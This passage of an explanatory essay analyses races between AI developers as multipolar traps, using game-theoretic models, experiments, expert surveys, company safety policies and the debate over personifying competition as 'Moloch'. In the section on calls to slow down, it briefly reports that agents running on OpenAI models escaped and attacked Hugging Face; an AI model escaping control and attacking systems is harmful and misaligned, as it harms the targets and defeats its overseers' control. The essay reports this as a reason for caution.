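These agents faced a trap but no selection, since being greedy or generous didn't affect whether they survived or multiplied. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added selection. Their agents could see how others had recently behaved and could give up resources to provide others with a benefit larger than the giver's loss. The most successful agents in each generation survived and passed their strategies on to new ones. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with much higher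 average scores than groups of GPT-4o agents. The selection rule was the same for both, so knowing that it favoured the richest agents was not enough to predict whether generosity would last.

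## Races between AI developers

The companies that build AI agents also have to decide how much advantage to give up by showing restraint. A company that spends three months testing a model may release it after a rival releases its own, and if the first very powerful system brings most of the rewards, every company has a reason to test less. Many writers on AI risk regard this race as the most important multipolar trap. Whether it is such a trap, and what would end it, depends on how much a company gains by cutting safety work while its rivals don't.

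### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the system. Only the winning team's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is 0.7, the project succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

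A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

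*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and as long as *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, the probability of disaster is:

1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader only has to deter the runner-up. Let the leader's advantage in capability be Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level of *s* − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its advantage is large enough. For *μ* below *e*, the probability of disaster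 is:

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1))

The table applies these formulas, or their counterparts for larger *μ*, to four races.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a larger *μ* always reduce the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when *μ* is high and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, with an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams but 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

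Information increases the risk because it lets teams work out when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams in a hostile race might do better to keep what they know secret, but add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

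They also recommend reducing enmity, for example by merging teams or agreeing on common aims. This helps less than one might expect when teams know only their own capability. With two teams, a *μ* of 1 and an enmity of only 0.01, the formula still gives a 34 percent chance of disaster. These teams hardly care who wins, but a weak team that was more cautious would risk losing to an even weaker one taking even fewer precautions. So it cuts safety mainly because it doesn't trust the others to be careful.

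### Dilemmas and stag hunts

A race between companies that want to win and a race between companies that distrust each other can look the same from outside. To see the difference, suppose that two equal companies, A and B, each choose once between taking care and racing. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
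| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing raises a company's payoff by 1 whatever the other company does. Ending the race requires a penalty of more than 1 for racing, and someone who can detect racing and collect the penalty.

The second table is the same except that a company racing alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid poorly tested products.

| | B takes care | B races |
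|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. If the probability that B takes care is *p*, taking care is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A should take care whenever *p* is above one half. Both companies can still end up racing, because neither wants to be the only careful one. To avoid this, each needs only good reason to believe that the other will take care, since neither gains by cheating once both are careful.

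A disaster that would hurt both companies can turn the first game into the second. Suppose the disaster would lower each company's payoff by 10, and its probability is 20 percent if one company races and 25 percent if both do. In the first table, racing alone is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual care. But if B is already racing, A gets −1.5 by joining and −2 by holding back. Each company would therefore race only if the other did. If the second racer added as much risk as the first, joining would give A −3, and care would be better whatever the other company did.

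A company weighs the risk that its own racing adds, multiplied by its own loss. If a lone racer added only 5 percentage points, racing alone would still be worth 3.5, and the dilemma would remain, even if the disaster would harm the rest of the world thousands of times more than the company. A company convinced that its own system would be safer than its rival's may also think that winning the race *reduces* the risk, and both companies can believe this at once. The shared danger gives a company with this belief a reason to go faster.

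### Private risk and the speed of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams that take risks bear most of the danger themselves. Unsafe teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, so the model includes selection by imitation.

When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two safe teams get half the prize each. Two unsafe teams also share it, but they reach it *s* times as soon. Allowing for the time saved and the risk *p* of a setback, each gets *s*(1 − *p*)/2. An unsafe team racing a safe one gets *s*(1 − *p*), and the safe team gets nothing. Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But imitation favours safety only when a safe team does better on average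 than an unsafe one against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Racing alone beats mutual safety only while *p* is below 67 percent, so the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 percent, and from 67 to 78 percent they are in a stag hunt in which they tend to end up racing. Below 33 percent, safety rules would reduce welfare in the model, and in some long races risk-taking would even need encouragement. But welfare here means the developers' average payoff, so a rule that costs developers money may still be worthwhile if it protects people who aren't in the race.

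A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), models developers in networks where some have far more influence than others, and finds that this inequality affects the outcome. Results for two equal teams may not carry over to an industry with a few very large developers.

### An experiment with human players

The players in these models calculate or imitate, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played companies in two-player races. Each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Races lasted nine rounds on average, but nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. A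 winner who had always chosen Unsafe then had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

The groups played different kinds of games. In the 10 percent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe, so racing didn't leave both players worse off. In the 60 percent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only 27 each. One who always chose Unsafe against a player who always chose Safe could expect 49, which is still less than the 59 each could expect if both always chose Safe, as in a stag hunt.

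Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions held up. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 60 percent as at 90, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. Further analysis showed that players responded to each other's moves. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A Safe move therefore also made a Safe reply more likely, which is encouraging if real races are stag hunts.

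The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

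### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or the much lower threshold of $100 billion in financial losses.

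With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate fell to about 7 percent, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent. The second scenario assumes that organisations and governments make these efforts, but in a trap the difficulty is getting them to do so. The lower estimate therefore doesn't show that experts think races are fairly easy to control. Saeri and colleagues describe a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. The survey records the beliefs of informed people who also know the theory, so their answers are not independent evidence for it.

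### Safety promises that depend on rivals

One way out of a race is to promise to be careful as long as others are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), listed as current on December 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), works partly like this. Before a rewrite in February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new policy drops that commitment because of what it calls a "collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

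In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic would at least match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation the race models describe. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

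The second promise would help in a stag hunt, because rivals would know that being careful won't put them at a disadvantage to Anthropic. It resembles the switch that ran a fish farmer's filter only while all the other filters were running. The farmers could look at each other's filters, but Anthropic warns that it often won't have enough information to know whether its conditions apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

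Such clauses are steps in a race to the bottom, and Anthropic adopted its clause because of what rivals might do. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It is harder to tell how much the change reduced safety, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once doing so became difficult.

The new policy also makes it easier to excuse a risk by pointing at competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that a model can be dangerous in absolute terms yet add little marginal risk, "because you should see the other guy". Suppose five developers each independently create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, for a total of nearly 10 percent. Each developer, like each of the fish farmers with his waste, can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of that risk in place.

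The policy faced an early test in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, a judgment based on what it expected from future models. At that threshold, the company plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and look for ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers, among other measures. The stricter standards remain recommendations. Outsiders can't fully check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic withheld information that might speed up other developers. Armstrong and colleagues had described this conflict in 2013, noting that the information that would let rivals trust each other can also help them race.

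### The race to the top

Competition might also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

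The argument is sound if the rewards for care are large enough. In the first payoff table, rewards worth more than 1 to every careful company would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. The evidence for their size is mostly the testimony of someone who runs one of the competing companies. The mechanism, like the California effect, should also work best for practices that outsiders can check. For example, a recruit can more easily find out whether a company lets in outside evaluators than whether it rushed a training run.

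At least one AI developer appears to have copied a rival's safety precaution. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), though it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling months behind, so the example is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a precaution that required a large sacrifice.

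Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy. Leading the field gives a company more power to raise other developers' standards, but it also accelerates the field. His critics can therefore see a successful model as speeding up the race, while he can see the same model as a better example for others.

### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He argued that this was necessary because AI had begun to accelerate AI research drastically, and because agents running on OpenAI models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Critics of the domestication argument also cited this escape. Amodei proposed outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments.

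Rivals agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed toward the right path. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was a bid for regulation that suited the companies, or an election-season stunt.

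Sacks's challenge is fair if the companies are in a stag hunt, or if each would lose little by slowing down first. It is less fair if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company, like Schelling's hockey players, can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. In either case, an agreement among American companies would end the race between them but reduce their lead over Chinese developers, and Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as that lead allows.

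The American companies also risked breaking antitrust law, because a court could see a joint slowdown as a cartel that made customers wait longer for better models. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

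The suit is only an allegation, but it shows how antitrust law could obstruct either remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would need an agreement with penalties, which is the kind antitrust authorities look for. In a stag hunt, each company might only need to announce that it would be careful if the others were, but the plaintiffs treat very similar announcements as evidence of an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough for companies that need only assurance.

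The law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Companies can therefore more plausibly use antitrust law to excuse the lack of a joint limit than the lack of any restraint.

### Words and conduct

In a strict trap, no company would give up a significant advantage unless its rivals had to do the same, but a company's leaders might well call for everyone to slow down. In both payoff tables, a company that intends to race gets 4 if its rival takes care. If the rival doesn't, the company gets only 1 in the first table and 2 in the second, so it gains by persuading the rival to be careful. A sincere company and a cynical one would therefore say much the same thing, and readers can't tell them apart from the September statements. The statements may also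 have had a political purpose. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose.

Conduct that requires a sacrifice is better evidence, and the record is mixed. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work. That may have been a real sacrifice, though a company can have several reasons for postponing a sale. Anthropic went ahead with its own share offering and released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, about eight weeks after Amodei's essay.

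Then, on November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It continued smaller-scale research but paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay did not depend on a rival doing the same first, so if the company keeps to it, it will have done something that a strict version of the trap claim rules out. A defender of the claim could answer that six weeks is too short to count as a significant advantage, and nobody outside the company knows how much money or ground it will lose.

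The delay would apparently slow the race only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The figure comes from a model with uncertain assumptions, but it fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk. A company can evidently hold back when its rivals don't and still have little effect on the race.

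A delay that lasted only as long as rivals matched it would be more informative about which game the companies are in, especially if evaluators inside each company could confirm that nobody had started a large training run. If the companies are in a stag hunt, they should keep to the delay without penalties once they trust the checks. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, some will look for ways to train where the evaluators can't see.

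## What treating competition as an agent adds and distorts

When Anthropic delayed its next training run, people who call the race between AI developers Moloch could have predicted that rivals would use the time to catch up. That prediction requires only that the rivals' incentives hadn't changed. They could also have predicted that Moloch would find a way to make the company start again, but this requires something that noticed the delay and worked to end it.

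The table sorts conclusions people draw from phrases such as "Moloch wants" or "the market is optimizing", with an AI example for each.

| Conclusion | Example about AI | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one competitor changes little | "If one AI company closed, the race would go on." | Several others with the same incentives |
| Another takes its place | "A chief executive who refuses to cut testing will lose the job to one who agrees." | Owners who gain from less testing and can find a replacement |
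| The drift resumes after a disturbance | "When a six-month pause ends, developers will cut corners again." | Incentives that the pause didn't change |
| Foresight | "The race is putting AI into hospitals now so that nobody can switch it off later." | Someone who plans ahead |
| Deception | "The market will look safe until regulators relax." | Someone who hides an intention |
| Resistance to reform | "Competition will defeat any treaty on AI." | Someone who gains enough from defeating treaties to keep trying |
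| One stable goal | "Competition wants an economy without people." | A goal that survives a change of incentives |
| Blame | "Moloch is responsible for untested models." | Someone who understood the harm and could have helped prevent it |

Competition can meet the requirements in the top three rows even if nobody intends the result. Only an agent can meet those in the other five. A company, a trade association or an AI system may be such an agent, so the claims in those rows can still be true, but whoever makes them should name the agent and give evidence about it. For example, a firm that sells hospital software may well want its product to be hard to remove, and a hospital can insist on a contract that lets it switch.

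Even the structural conclusions depend on details. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, when enmity and *μ* are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, removing one of five teams lowers the risk of disaster only from 80 to 75 percent, while removing one of two lowers it from 50 percent to zero. If developers are in a stag hunt, they might stay careful after a pause that taught them to trust each other.

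### Explaining a pattern without a planner

*Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) uses Adam Smith's phrase for explanations that trace an apparently designed pattern to people who had no such pattern in mind. Some describe a filter that eliminates whatever doesn't fit, as customers eliminated the late-rising bakers. Others describe an equilibrium, in which each person adjusts to the people nearby and so changes what those people face, as the concert-goers did when they stood up. Both the selection claim and the trap claim can therefore be invisible-hand explanations.

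A hidden-hand explanation attributes events that look accidental or unrelated to a plan. Conspiracy theories are extreme examples. "Moloch" sounds like a hidden-hand explanation, although most people who use the name have an invisible-hand explanation in mind, in which the outcome arises without anyone planning it.

A model by Thomas Schelling, described in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987), illustrates the difference. Thirty-five black and 35 white people live along a street in random order. Each is content unless their colour is in the minority among the nine nearest houses, counting their own, and anyone discontented moves to the nearest spot that suits them. After two rounds of moving, everyone is content and the street consists of six segregated clusters. An observer might suspect a housing office of sorting people by colour. The model shows that segregation could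 arise without a planner, but officials and lenders did sort people by colour in many American cities, so only historical records can show how segregation actually arose.

Curren was refining an account that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit published in 1978. He argues that explaining how a pattern arose doesn't explain why it lasts. An AI race might start because founders distrust a rival and continue because investors expect returns, in which case restoring trust would no longer end it.

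Ullmann-Margalit distinguished aggregate explanations, which show how many separate actions add up to a pattern, from evolutionary ones, in which a pattern lasts because it helps the society that has it. *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit 1997) argues that conservatives' use of the invisible hand against social planners comes from confusing the two. The confusion could help them because it lets someone go from "nobody planned this market" to "this market must work well". Talk of Moloch encourages the opposite mistake of assuming that anything unplanned must be destructive. Nozick points out that an invisible-hand explanation is descriptive and that the pattern it explains may be good or bad.

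### Two personified claims in mechanical terms

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, says in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023) that Moloch thrives on imperfect information. Her example is Olympic doping. Suppose a runner thinks that each of thirty opponents, independently, has a 5 percent chance of doping. The chance that at least one of them is doping is then 79 percent, and the runner may decide to dope too, even if they would have stayed clean in a clean race. Better tests with published results could prevent this.

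But some runners would dope if they could get away with it, even if they knew their opponents were clean. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, information about capability can make teams less careful. Boeree's claim is therefore right about races in which people cheat because they distrust each other, but may be wrong about others. The translation makes this condition explicit, but it takes two paragraphs instead of Boeree's one sentence and loses her suggestion that doping has something in common with polluted rivers and AI.

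Critch remarks in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers are automated first. In mechanical terms, a company that automates either group works faster, and its rivals copy it or fall behind. Automating the other group then offers the next gain in speed.

The claim is easier to question when stated step by step. If engineers are replaced first, the managers who decide on the next step still have their own jobs to protect. If managers are replaced first, perhaps nobody making the decision has that interest. The order could therefore affect how far automation goes. However, Critch's wording, unlike the step-by-step version, lets people predict the outcome and look for ways to change it without knowing the order of events.

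### The case for a villain

Boeree thinks it is useful to personify competition as Moloch, "a bad guy with a name and a face", because people find it hard to unite against an abstraction. One of her examples is beauty filters on social media. When she applied one to a photo of herself that she liked, she stopped liking the original. She thinks most women dislike how the filters affect them, but influencers use filters because prettier pictures win more followers. Someone who has learned to look for Moloch may ask what the app rewards before blaming a teenager for using a filter.

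The same habit is useful for AI. Forcing out one reckless chief executive leaves the next one with the same incentives, whereas a testing rule that binds every developer changes those incentives. Critch thinks we can look at the process without ignoring the actors. He compares the two views to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other.

Readers of Alexander's essay have argued about whether people should use myths this way, a style some of them call "mythic mode". Defenders say that sound arguments often fail to change what people do, and that a myth can succeed where an argument doesn't. Critics answer that a myth works equally well for a false idea. They also complain that the essay leaves readers unaware of the economics of externalities and free riding.

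*Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue whose title plays on Alexander's, illustrates the critics' worry. One character sees Mot, the Canaanite god of death, wherever a patient suffers from a disease. Mot stands for the technology that people still lack, so fear of him is a reason to develop AI faster. He is about as vivid as Moloch, so how frightening each god is doesn't help anyone decide between them.

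Other people have looked for a plainer name than Moloch, such as "mutual sacrifice trap". One objection was that "sacrifice" implies a deliberate choice, when people in these races often don't realise what they are giving up. Participants in the discussion could also all use the name Moloch without noticing that they meant different things by it. One meant competitions in which the losses exceed the gains, while another meant paying too much attention to whatever is easy to measure.

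### Excuses and the people who set the rules

Critics of personification can also call it reification. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* quotes the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, who used the word for cases where "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing". The essay applies this idea to people who see AI as an independent being, but the idea also applies to competition. The sentence "The market demands faster releases" refers to customers, investors and managers, who each want particular things. Listing them makes it possible to ask which of them would accept a delay.

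Treating competition as an agent draws attention away from the people involved, including those who set the rules. In Boeree's example, the influencers are trapped, but the company that runs the app chose to offer the filters and could remove them. Removing them might lose it some users to competitors, but it has far more control than any influencer. Nozick describes institutions whose designers arrange the incentives to produce a certain pattern, which is then "invisible to those within the institution but not to its designers". He also sketches how a ruling class might form without anyone intending it and later maintain itself on purpose. An AI race could similarly start by accident and continue partly because some companies lobby against rules that would slow everyone down.

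Treating competition as an agent can also excuse people who do have choices. Foresight alone doesn't make someone responsible for a pattern. In Curren's example, people in a market may foresee that the price of beets will rise without being able to affect it. Curren suggests that an invisible-hand explanation requires only that no person or group combines foresight, effort and the power to bring the pattern about. These criteria are also a reasonable starting point for assigning responsibility for failing to stop a race. Unlike a single fish farmer, who has almost no power over the lake, the leaders of the largest AI companies have a great deal of power over the race.

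Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that four leaders of AI companies, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all say that AI is very dangerous. She asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause, and from approaching China's leader if they needed him. Events that September partly answered her question, when the leaders called for a slowdown and an antitrust suit followed. The leaders face real obstacles, but they also have real influence. A developer who can't safely pause alone can still support a rule that binds everyone, and deserves more blame for lobbying against such a rule than for failing to pause alone.

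### Fatalism

Describing competition as a god makes resisting it seem pointless. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero pressure as unlimited. Grace lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns appear to have slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

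These examples show that competition does not always get a profitable technology built quickly. They are weaker evidence about AI, which now attracts far more money than cloning ever did and is no longer likely to be delayed by neglect, as penicillin was.

Grace also doubts that the incentives in AI amount to an arms race. In a simple game Grace describes, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which reduces the builder's payoff by 1. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. When the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Between 45 and 90 percent, each should build only if the other does, and above 90 percent neither should build. Grace used a 50 percent chance as an example and stressed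 that all the numbers were made up.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares denying that AI is an arms race to pointing at champions absorbed in a game of chess and denying that it is a tournament. AI companies say they are racing and act like it, but they could still be wrong that going fast is good for them.

### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of the story that a race is under way. The story has been useful to companies that want less regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that opponents of a 2024 California bill, which would have required companies to test powerful models before release, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz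 paid for the site. The same article reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI, and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in both the United States and China use the idea of an arms race to oppose regulation.

How far China is racing is uncertain. Transformer notes that China's main national AI plan focuses on spreading applications through industry and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. But the country's latest five-year plan mentions exploring general AI, several Chinese chief executives say they want to build it, and published plans may not reveal everything a government is doing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the real race as mainly between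 American companies.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. In the earlier stag hunt between two AI companies, taking care is the better choice if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to take care. If each side puts that chance at 60 percent, care is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both are careful. If speeches about an unstoppable race lower the estimate to 40 percent, care is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race, even though neither side's technology or aims have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because both sides would race anyway. Such talk therefore does the most damage in races that trust could have prevented. Telling developers that Moloch will make their rivals cheat can have the same effect.

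Fernández Domingos and Han found that players' choices in the first round of their race experiment predicted their later behaviour. A story about rivals that changed those first choices might therefore have a lasting effect, but it may also be that cautious people are cautious throughout. A version of the experiment could test this directly by telling half the players that competition always forces people to cut corners and giving the other half only the payoffs.
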